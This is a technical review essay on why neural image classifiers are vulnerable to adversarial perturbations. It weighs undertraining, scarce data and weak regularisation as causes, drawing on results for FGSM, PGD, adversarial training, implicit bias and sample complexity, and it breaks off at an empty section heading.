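# Why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs: too little training, poor data and weak regularisation

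## What is adversarial vulnerability, and what would show its cause?

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a machine-learning model to give a wrong answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers. A neural network that classifies images takes the brightness values of the pixels and computes a score for every possible label. Its layers multiply the values by coefficients, or weights, and add the results, with simple nonlinear functions between layers. The network learns these coefficients from labelled examples. Such networks can label new photographs very accurately, but an attacker who knows the coefficients can usually take a photograph that the network labels correctly and cause an error by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

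Some explanations attribute adversarial vulnerability to ordinary shortcomings in how a network was trained. The network may have had too little training or too few examples, its data may have had wrong labels or little variety, or it may have lacked regularisation to keep its coefficients small. Each explanation predicts that correcting the shortcoming should reduce the vulnerability, and experiments can test this.

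### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Write f for the classifier and x for an input that f correctly assigns to its true label y. An adversarial example is an input x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size in a stated norm, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes the norms in common use. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change.

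The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels (28 by 28), each with a brightness from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by 0.1, which gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. But an L2 budget of 2.8 also lets the attacker turn seven pixels from black to white, which the L∞ budget forbids. Neither norm really measures what people notice. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, point out that norm limits leave out some attacks, such as placing a visible sticker in the scene.

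An input's margin is the distance from it to the nearest point where the classifier's decision changes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave any input unchanged.

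### How researchers measure it

Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require checking every point within the budget around every test image, which is rarely feasible for a large network. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This count is an upper estimate, because a stronger attack may cause errors on images where a weaker one failed.

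The simplest attack in wide use comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training works by lowering a loss J, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The attack raises the same loss, this time by changing the image rather than the coefficients θ. The input gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, so for a small perturbation

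J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · ∇ₓJ.

Under an L∞ budget each pixel can move by up to ε regardless of the others. The largest increase therefore comes from moving every pixel by the full ε, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single gradient computation. With ε = 0.007, it changed the output of GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, from "panda" to "gibbon". On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, it produced error rates of 99.9% in a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network (a deep network built from piecewise-linear units). A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that people still read such digits without difficulty.

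FGSM trusts the linear approximation over the whole distance ε. Where the loss surface bends, the step can land in the wrong place and the attack understates the vulnerability. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced as an attack on neural networks, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the rule as

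xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the budget back to the nearest point inside it. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. Durgule ran 20 steps of size 0.25ε on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, repeated each attack from three random starts, and counted an image as broken if any start succeeded. He also recorded how the loss rose along the way, and found similar curves in adversarially trained models whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The path of an attack is no substitute for its result.

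With PGD, the experimenter must still choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes the model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, removes most of these choices. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a method that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Durgule says that the measured robustness of many defences fell significantly under this stricter evaluation.

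### Ordinary training, adversarial training and weight decay

Ordinary training looks for the coefficients θ that give the lowest average loss on n unaltered training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

Nothing in this formula mentions the points near xᵢ. A network can reach a loss close to zero and still change its answer a short distance from every training image. Adversarial training, in its standard form, puts those points into the objective:

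minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

Serban and colleagues derive this min-max problem from robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics for optimising against the worst case within stated limits. In practice, each training step first uses an attack such as PGD to approximate the inner maximum for a batch of images, then adjusts the coefficients to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Using PGD multiplies the computation needed for training, because every update requires several extra gradient calculations.

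A flexible network can also fit its training examples too closely, including accidents that new data do not share. This is overfitting, and its usual sign is a training error well below the test error. Regularisation is the general name for measures against it. The oldest of them penalises large coefficients. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that first described adversarial examples in deep networks, added the term λ Σᵢ wᵢ²/k to the loss of their MNIST models, where the wᵢ are the coefficients, k is the number of units in the layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative of that term with respect to wᵢ is 2λwᵢ/k. For gradient descent with step size η the update then becomes

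wᵢ ← (1 − 2ηλ/k) wᵢ − η ∂J/∂wᵢ.

Each step first shrinks every coefficient by a fixed proportion and then applies the ordinary correction, hence the name weight decay. With η = 0.1 and 2λ/k = 0.01, a coefficient that receives no correction shrinks by a thousandth per step. The shrinking rule is equivalent to the L2 penalty for plain gradient descent, but not for optimisers that rescale each coefficient's gradient separately, which many networks use today.

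### How the three-cause claim arose

Serban and colleagues trace attacks on classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by altering the text of messages. In 2013, researchers were surprised to find how small a change could fool a neural network. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for the smallest L2 perturbation that would move an image to a chosen wrong label. They succeeded for every sample they tried, on MNIST networks, on the photograph classifier AlexNet and on a network that had learned from YouTube images. Two of the MNIST networks had 0% training error and about 1.6% test error. An average change of roughly 0.06 per pixel (measured as the root of the mean squared change) reduced their accuracy on the training images to zero. The direction of the perturbation mattered far more than its size, since random noise with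 a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples exploit accidental flaws that a network picks up from its particular training data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks separately on each. They then made adversarial examples from test images for a network trained on one half and tried them on a network of the same design trained on the other. With the smallest effective perturbations, the second network's error rate was 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. With perturbations enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, it was 43%, against 2.7% for noise. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting" to a model or a training set. That is a fair reading, but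 the error rate fell from 100% on the original network to 43% on the second, so the effect may depend partly on the data sample.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the cause was a mystery, and that speculative explanations pointed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, "perhaps combined with insufficient model averaging and insufficient regularization". They called these hypotheses unnecessary because roughly linear behaviour in a high-dimensional input space is enough to produce adversarial examples. To test the role of model averaging, they trained twelve maxout networks, each from a different random start. The ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of FGSM examples aimed at the whole ensemble. They had less evidence on regularisation because their trial of weight decay was small.

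The rejected idea survived, and at least one later paper misattributed it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) credits Szegedy with the view that adversarial examples exist because networks are too nonlinear and poorly regularised, but Szegedy's 2013 paper does not give poor regularisation as the cause. It suggests a new regulariser as a possible improvement, which may explain the confusion. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) argues directly that the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting and that a suitable level of regularisation avoids them, although its mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers.

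Training and data came to be blamed in a similar way. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) comes close to the full three-part claim. It reports a view that blames deficient objective functions and training procedures, along with datasets that are too small and too uniform, and cites Gu and Rigazio among its sources. However, deficient training is not the same as too little training. According to Serban and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio suspected that the objective itself might be wrong, in which case training longer would not help.

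In 2020, Serban and colleagues found no universally accepted hypothesis for why networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Akhtar and colleagues wrote a year later that many of the proposed explanations fail to generalise and that the rest often conflict. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists complex nonlinear decision boundaries as a cause but also describes many networks as almost linear. Both can be true if, for instance, a network is close to linear in some regions and strongly curved in others, a hypothesis that Serban and colleagues attribute to Luo and colleagues. Even if the proposed causes are compatible, listing them does not show how much each one contributes.

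### What would count as evidence

Part of the disagreement is about the word "cause". A *sufficient* cause always produces the vulnerability, whatever else is true of the network. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient. Even if they are right, scarce data or large coefficients could still make a network more vulnerable. A *necessary* cause is one without which the vulnerability does not occur, so a single vulnerable network that lacks the supposed cause is enough to refute the claim. A *contributing* cause changes how vulnerable a network is without being either sufficient or necessary, so the size of its effect matters. People arguing over the three explanations often confuse these meanings. For example, a reader may see that more data raises robust accuracy by a few points and conclude that adversarial examples exist because of a lack of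 data.

To show that a factor even contributes to vulnerability, an experimenter has to change it and hold the others fixed. This is hard because changing one factor can change another. Doubling the training set while keeping the number of passes through it also doubles the number of coefficient updates, so any gain could come from longer training. Removing wrongly labelled images makes the set smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues used a control to separate such effects in adversarial training. Their maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% when they trained a larger version partly on such examples. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% in one version of the control and 90.4% in another, so merely seeing altered images did not account for the gain.

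That result is also weak because the test used the same attack as the training. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, report that later work traced the apparent robustness of such early adversarial training to gradient masking, in which an attack fails because it gets no useful gradient, even though adversarial examples still exist.

A network can appear robust to FGSM without being any less vulnerable. If a two-label classifier gives the correct label a score 10 higher than the wrong one, the usual cross-entropy loss changes at a rate of about 0.000045 per unit of score difference. That is enough for FGSM, which uses only the sign. Multiplying all the coefficients and constants of the last layer by 100 raises the score difference to 1,000 and lowers the rate to about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which a computer working at normal precision rounds to zero. FGSM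 then adds ε times the sign of zero, which is zero, so the image does not change and passes as robust. But the same label still scores highest for every possible input, so the network makes the same decisions as before and every old adversarial example still works. An experimenter who relied on FGSM here would wrongly conclude that large coefficients protect a network.

Something very similar happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. The method divides the scores by a constant during training. Removing the division afterwards enlarges the scores, which makes the gradient vanish. Existing attacks failed against it. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), then designed attacks that did not depend on the vanished gradient and found that distillation had only limited value. Wiyatno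 and colleagues report that several defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 also failed shortly after acceptance. Testing a defence therefore requires a strong attack, preferably one with a component that uses no gradients.

Robust accuracy should be reported alongside clean accuracy because a network can resist attacks without being accurate. A network that answers "7" to every image is immune to attack, but on MNIST its clean and robust accuracy are both near 10%. Heavy regularisation can push a network somewhat in that direction, so that it classifies fewer images correctly but has larger margins on those it gets right. Raising robust accuracy while clean accuracy holds steady is therefore better evidence that a factor is part of the cause than raising it at the expense of clean accuracy.

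A negative result also depends on the training method. If ten times more data leaves robust accuracy near zero under ordinary training, data may still matter, because ordinary training does not optimise for robustness. The same data might make a large difference under adversarial training. An experiment on any of the three factors therefore needs to state which objective the network was minimising, and a claim that the factor makes no difference needs a test under both ordinary and adversarial training.

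## Are networks fragile because they are trained too little?

"Insufficient training" can mean two things, and people who blame it for fragility often do not say which. The optimiser may have stopped before the weights settled, in which case more steps would help. Or the objective may contain nothing about the points near each example, in which case the network needs a different objective, however long it trains. There is strong evidence that the objective matters, but only weak evidence that more steps help outside the simplest models.

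### Extra steps for a linear classifier

A network can reach zero training error before training has finished. The MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues made no errors on their training images and still failed under tiny perturbations, but their loss could have fallen further. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out what further training does to a linear classifier, which predicts the label y = +1 or −1 from the sign of the score w·x. They assumed separable data, meaning that some w classifies every training example correctly. The usual loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), shrinks as y w·x grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps lengthening w indefinitely. The classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of w, because w and 2w give the same sign for every input.

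The direction also fixes the L2 margin, since the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score y w·x of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. That shortest vector is also the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The first term grows and the second does not, so w gradually turns towards the maximum-margin direction, although nobody put the margin into the loss. Researchers call such a tendency the implicit bias of the optimiser. It arises here because each example pulls on w with a strength of about exp(−y w·x). An example with a score of 10 pulls some 22,000 times harder than one with a score of 20, so late in training the examples nearest the boundary determine almost every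 update.

Too little training can make a linear model vulnerable. In the test data that Soudry and colleagues used, the examples nearest the boundary between the classes are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), labelled +1, and the opposite points (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), labelled −1. The vector w = (1, 0) classifies all four correctly, but its boundary is only 0.5 from two of them. The boundary for w = (1, 1) is 1.41 from all four. A classifier that stopped training at (1, 0) would make no errors on these points but would have about a third of the margin it could have had.

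The margin grows slowly, with its shortfall shrinking in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. The natural logarithm of a thousand is 6.9 and that of a million is 13.8, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the shortfall, and halving it again takes a trillion steps. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, so it drops about a thousandfold between a thousand steps and a million. Anyone judging by the loss would therefore consider training finished long before the margin stopped growing.

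That slow rate assumes a fixed step size. The gradient shrinks as the scores grow, but Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that larger steps can compensate. For the exponential loss, the gap then shrinks as log(t)/√t, or about 16-fold between a thousand and a million steps. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) reports a faster rate of 1/t, due to Ji and Telgarsky. Part of the apparent shortage of steps therefore comes from a poor choice of step size.

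The choice of optimiser matters too. In a simulation by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a popular method that rescales each coefficient's gradient separately, had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million passes through the data. The L2 margin is also the wrong target against an L∞ attacker, because the L∞ distance to the boundary is |w·x| divided by the sum of the absolute coefficients. Coordinate descent, which changes one coefficient at a time, maximises that distance. The optimiser therefore determines the norm in which longer training improves robustness.

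Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Convolutional networks are the standard design for images and apply the same small filters across the whole picture.

| Epochs | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error | L2 norm of last layer |
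|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% | 13.6 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% | 20.3 |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% | 27.5 |

The validation error, measured on images outside the training set, kept falling slightly even after the training error reached zero. The validation loss rose because growing coefficients make the remaining mistakes more confident. But the experiment measured errors only on clean images. Repeating it with an FGSM attack could give misleading results. The last column shows that the last layer's coefficients doubled in size, and large scores can make gradients vanish. FGSM relies on those gradients, so it might fail against a long-trained network even if the network isn't robust.

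### Why more steps do not cure ReLU networks

Linear classifiers are a poor guide to networks with hidden layers. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A two-layer ReLU network computes

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

and its sign gives the label. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had extended part of the linear result to such networks. They studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly, the direction of its coefficients θ converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of this problem:

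minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

This looks like the linear problem, except that θ now holds the coefficients of both layers. In a linear classifier, the smallest coefficients that satisfy the constraints give the largest distance between the examples and the boundary, but this is not guaranteed in a network with a hidden layer.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example that can be checked by hand. Take d inputs and d training examples, each with the value √d in one position and zero everywhere else, and label half of them +1 and half −1. With d = 784, as in MNIST, every example has length 28. Now compare two networks, each with one hidden unit per example:

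- The robust network sets wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d, bⱼ = −1 and vⱼ = yⱼ. Each example activates only its own unit, and the negative bias keeps the others off. No perturbation with an L2 size below √d/2 = 14 changes a label.
- The fragile network sets wⱼ = xⱼ/d, bⱼ = 0 and vⱼ = yⱼ. Each example again activates only its own unit, but all the others sit exactly at their threshold, where the slightest push switches them on. A perturbation that pushes all 392 units of the opposite label a little has a size of only 2√2 ≈ 2.8, and it moves the output from +1 to −1.

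Both networks give exactly the right output, +1 or −1, on every training example. But the sum of all the squared coefficients and biases is 1,572 in the robust network and 785 in the fragile one. An implicit bias towards small coefficients therefore steers an optimiser away from the robust solution.

The theorem by Vardi and colleagues covers more general data, with examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular. A network with at least one hidden unit per example can label all of them correctly and tolerate perturbations of order √d. Gradient flow instead converges to a network in which a perturbation of order √(d/m) flips the label of every training example, where m is the number of examples and both labels are reasonably common. If the examples are almost exactly perpendicular and m is proportional to d, the size of this perturbation does not grow with d. The same perturbation, up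 to its sign, works for every example and every two-layer network to which gradient flow could converge. This agrees with the common finding that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

The theorem has serious restrictions. It covers only two-layer networks and L2 perturbations, and it shows vulnerability only on the training examples. It also requires fewer examples than the input dimension d, and only about √d if the points are placed randomly. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger sets experimentally, training networks with 1,000 hidden units on up to d^1.5 random points, for d from 100 to 1,000. They steadily increased the step size until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, so the networks were not undertrained. At least 92% of the training points ended up at or close to the smallest score in the set, and a single perturbation much smaller than √d flipped all of those.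 Changing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so the networks could not learn anything that would generalise to new points.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data in k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, where every point takes the label of its cluster. It proves that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow classifies new points accurately if the training set has at least about k ln²(d) examples, where d is the input dimension. It also proves that a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the trained network's label for almost any new point, although another network exists that is just as accurate and tolerates perturbations of order √d. With about √d clusters, multiplying the input dimension by 10,000 makes the achievable margin 100 times larger, but the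 perturbation that fools the trained network only about 10 times larger.

The reason is similar to the one in the example with 784 inputs. Near a given point, the robust network responds only to changes along the direction of that point's own cluster, while the trained network responds to changes along all k cluster directions at once, much as a linear classifier does. An attacker can therefore move the trained network's input a little along each direction.

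Frei and colleagues show that when the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is accurate on the same training set and errs only under a perturbation of order √d. The examples therefore contain enough information for robust classification, but gradient flow on the ordinary loss does not use it. The fragility does not depend on a small training set either, because the theorem still holds when the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d.

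These results concern simple models and assume clean labels, no explicit regularisation and well-separated clusters. With only a handful of clusters, √(d/k) is of the same order as √d, so the theorem does not establish fragility. The results also describe only the end of training, so they do not show whether robustness rises or falls along the way. But they refute the claim that adversarial examples exist only because training stopped too soon, since a single counterexample is enough and they provide a whole family.

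### Networks that have had no training at all

Networks with random coefficients are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations before any training. Since they have not learned to classify inputs correctly, an adversarial perturbation here means a small change to the input that flips the sign of the output.

A linear function with random weights w gives an input x the score w·x. When the number of dimensions d is large, w is almost perpendicular to any given x, so the score is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives the distance from x to the boundary, about ‖x‖/√d. For an image with 784 pixels, that is 1/28 of the image's length ‖x‖, or 3.6%.

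Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that random ReLU networks are vulnerable at the same distance, up to logarithmic factors, and that following the gradient finds the perturbation. Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before it. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, replaced this requirement with a much milder condition on the widths. They showed that the gradient of a random network barely changes around a typical input, so the network is close enough to linear there for the two-line argument to apply. This supports the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

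The result requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the input dimension grows, and its bound on the perturbation gets exponentially weaker with each added layer. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the result fails for very deep random networks. If the depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, the network computes nearly the same output for every input, which makes it robust to attack but useless as a classifier.

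Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which these proofs did not cover. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) showed that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too, but the distance it proved was larger than necessary, and it gave no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to about ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. They proved that a single gradient step of about that size flips the output with probability at least 95%. Their theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU but allows smooth approximations to it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar methods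 would work for ReLU.

This may not explain much about trained networks. Vardi and colleagues object that trained networks are not random, so what holds before training may not hold after it. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with every image rescaled to length 28, and attacked 1,000 examples by gradient descent. Most attacks succeeded at a distance of a few units. The calculated distance for a random linear function is about 1, so the trained networks seem only slightly more robust than that.

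A random network has seen no examples, so scarce data or wrong labels cannot cause its sensitivity. It is also untrained, so these theorems leave open the possibility that training would remove the problem. Vardi and Frei's results rule out that possibility for two-layer networks trained on clustered or nearly perpendicular data. For deeper networks there is no comparable proof, only experimental evidence.

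### Changing the objective instead of the number of steps

The two hand-built networks with 784 inputs also show why extra training steps are the wrong remedy. Under the exponential loss exp(−y N(x)), which Vardi and colleagues used, both networks have a loss of exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 on every training example, so ordinary training does not favour either one. Their losses differ when an attacker can perturb each example by up to 3 in the L2 norm. The robust network's output keeps the right sign and a size of at least 0.79, so its loss is at most 0.46. The fragile network's output can take the wrong sign with a size of at least 1, which gives a loss of at least 2.72. Adversarial training minimises this worst-case loss, so it favours the robust network.

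Goodfellow and colleagues likewise argued in 2014 that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that resists small perturbations, but that training may not find one because ordinary training does not require this resistance. They instead minimised the average of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the coefficients changed. This greatly reduced their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples, while training on random noise of the same maximum size barely changed it.

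The noise control helps test whether networks simply need more training. Adding noise gives the network a new version of every image at every pass, within the same range of changes available to the attacker. It fails to protect the network because random changes mostly cancel out. If a linear score has 784 coefficients, all of size c, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by 784εc. Random changes of ±ε shift it by about √784 × εc = 28εc, which is 28 times less, and about half of those shifts are in the harmless direction. A network can therefore train on a great many noisy images that include none like the attacker's.

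The adversarially trained network was also larger, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. But without adversarial training, the larger network did slightly worse on clean test images, with an error of 1.14%. Adversarial training reduced that to 0.78%, so robustness improved without a loss of clean accuracy. Gradient masking may account for part of the improvement in robustness, but one result from Goodfellow and colleagues suggests it is not the whole explanation. FGSM examples made with the original network, whose gradients worked properly, fooled the adversarially trained one only 19.6% of the time. If masking had been the only change, those examples should have kept working. Still, a stronger attack on the adversarially trained network itself might have succeeded.

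In 2017, Madry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and tested each version against PGD, a stronger attack than FGSM, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. After ordinary training, the network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 3.5%. After training on FGSM examples, it classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly but none of the PGD examples, which is a clear case of gradient masking. After training on PGD examples, its robust accuracy was 45.8% and its clean accuracy had dropped to 87.3%. Longer ordinary training has not produced a comparable gain. However, the PGD-trained network still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack, so the training objective is a large cause of the vulnerability, though not the only one.

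### When longer adversarial training does harm

Longer adversarial training can make a network less robust on test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated Madry's CIFAR-10 experiment for 200 epochs, cutting the step size after epochs 100 and 150, and measured the test error under PGD throughout. This robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the robust error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and also found it on other image datasets and under L2 budgets.

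The loss of eight percentage points was large for the field. Rice and colleagues showed that plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, matched almost all the improvements reported for newer training algorithms. Part of the apparent progress had come from comparing new methods with a baseline trained for too long. They also tried common remedies for overfitting, including weight decay, but none on its own did significantly better than stopping early.

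Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a similar rule to stop their adversarial training. Their clean validation error had become nearly flat while the validation error on adversarial examples was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop. Clean error is a poor guide to when to stop. In the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, it was still falling slowly after thousands of epochs of ordinary training, whereas robust test accuracy under adversarial training can peak halfway through a 200-epoch run.

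Too little training cannot explain this pattern. By the end of training, the network resists attacks on far more of its training images than it did at the best stopping point, but on fewer new images. It has learned to be robust around the particular images it trained on, which suggests that the number of images limits adversarial training more than the length of training does.

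## Are networks fragile because they see too few examples?

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% under attack, with little difference between training and test images. They suspected that robust classification needs many more examples than ordinary classification, and they proved it for a simple kind of data.

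### Why robustness can need more examples

In their Gaussian model, each example is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1:

x = yθ + noise.

The positive class is centred on θ, a vector of length √d, and the negative class is centred on −θ. The noise is independent in every coordinate, with standard deviation σ. For example, let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1 and let σ = 0.6 × d^¼. With d = 10,000, σ is 6, so a single coordinate gives almost no information about the label, although all the coordinates together give a great deal.

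Suppose a learner sees one labelled example and uses w = yx as the coefficients of a linear classifier. On a new example, the signal in w matches the signal in the input at every coordinate, which adds 10,000 to the score for the correct label. The noise terms are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 3,650. The classifier is wrong only when the noise outweighs the signal, which happens on about 0.3% of new examples.

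An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute coefficients by moving every coordinate 0.25 in the harmful direction. The coefficients consist mostly of noise and have an average absolute size of about 4.85, so the attack removes about 12,100 from a typical score of 10,000. The robust error is 72%. Noise in the coefficients does little harm on clean inputs because its effects cancel, but the attacker chooses the sign of each change so that the effects add up.

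More examples fix this, because if the learner averages yᵢxᵢ over n examples, the signal in w stays the same and the noise shrinks by a factor of √n. With five examples, the attack removes only about 5,700, and the robust error falls to 0.6%. The table repeats the calculation for larger inputs, with the noise increased so that one example always gives a clean error of about 0.3%.

| Input dimension d | Examples needed for clean error below 1% | Examples needed for robust error below 1% (ε = 0.25) |
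|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 23 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 | 172 |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for this averaging method, as long as ε is not too large. They also proved that no other method can do much better. With fewer than ε²√d/log d examples, up to a constant factor, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

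The proof is based on a learner that makes the best possible use of the examples. After a few of them, its estimate of θ is a vector z with small entries, because the evidence is weak. If no entry exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. The two classes then look the same given everything the learner knows, so the same attack works against every other learner too. When σ = 60, as in the table's last row, and θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the theorem gives an expected robust error of at least 49.9% for any algorithm that has seen five examples.

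In this model, scarce data is the only cause of vulnerability. The classifier w = θ has almost no robust error, and a learner can approach it by averaging more examples, without adversarial training. But Schmidt and colleagues also studied data for which this explanation fails. In their Bernoulli model, every input coordinate is +1 or −1, and the label only slightly shifts the odds of each value. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. However, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any L∞ perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only one training example to reach high robust accuracy.

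MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of training examples it needed for robustness. Thresholding made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. How much data a network needs therefore depends on the kind of input and the network's architecture, as well as on the dimension. For natural images, the evidence has to come from experiments. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and found that clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

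### The space between the examples

A related explanation, the data-sparsity hypothesis, is that networks are vulnerable because most of the input space contains no training examples. Dividing each pixel's brightness range in half splits the space of MNIST images into 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, cells, and the 60,000 training images can occupy at most 60,000 of them. Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* that networks have enough spare coefficients to draw many different decision boundaries through the empty space. These boundaries can be equally accurate on real images, but some pass much closer to those images than others.

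They tested this by using random noise to generate unlabelled points over a wide area around the training data, and penalising the network for changing its output quickly at those points. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a small subset of the photograph collection ImageNet), the decision boundary was further from the data than when they applied the penalty to the training images alone. Noise worked almost as well as unlabelled images from other datasets. However, the new points affected training through the penalty, so the experiment does not show that filling the space would help a network trained with an ordinary objective.

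Sparse training data also only partly explains fragility, because it allows a decision boundary to pass close to the examples but does not force it to. In the clustered data that Frei and colleagues analysed, gradient descent produced a fragile network, while a nearest-neighbour classifier using the same sparse training set was robust.

### Adding photographs without labels

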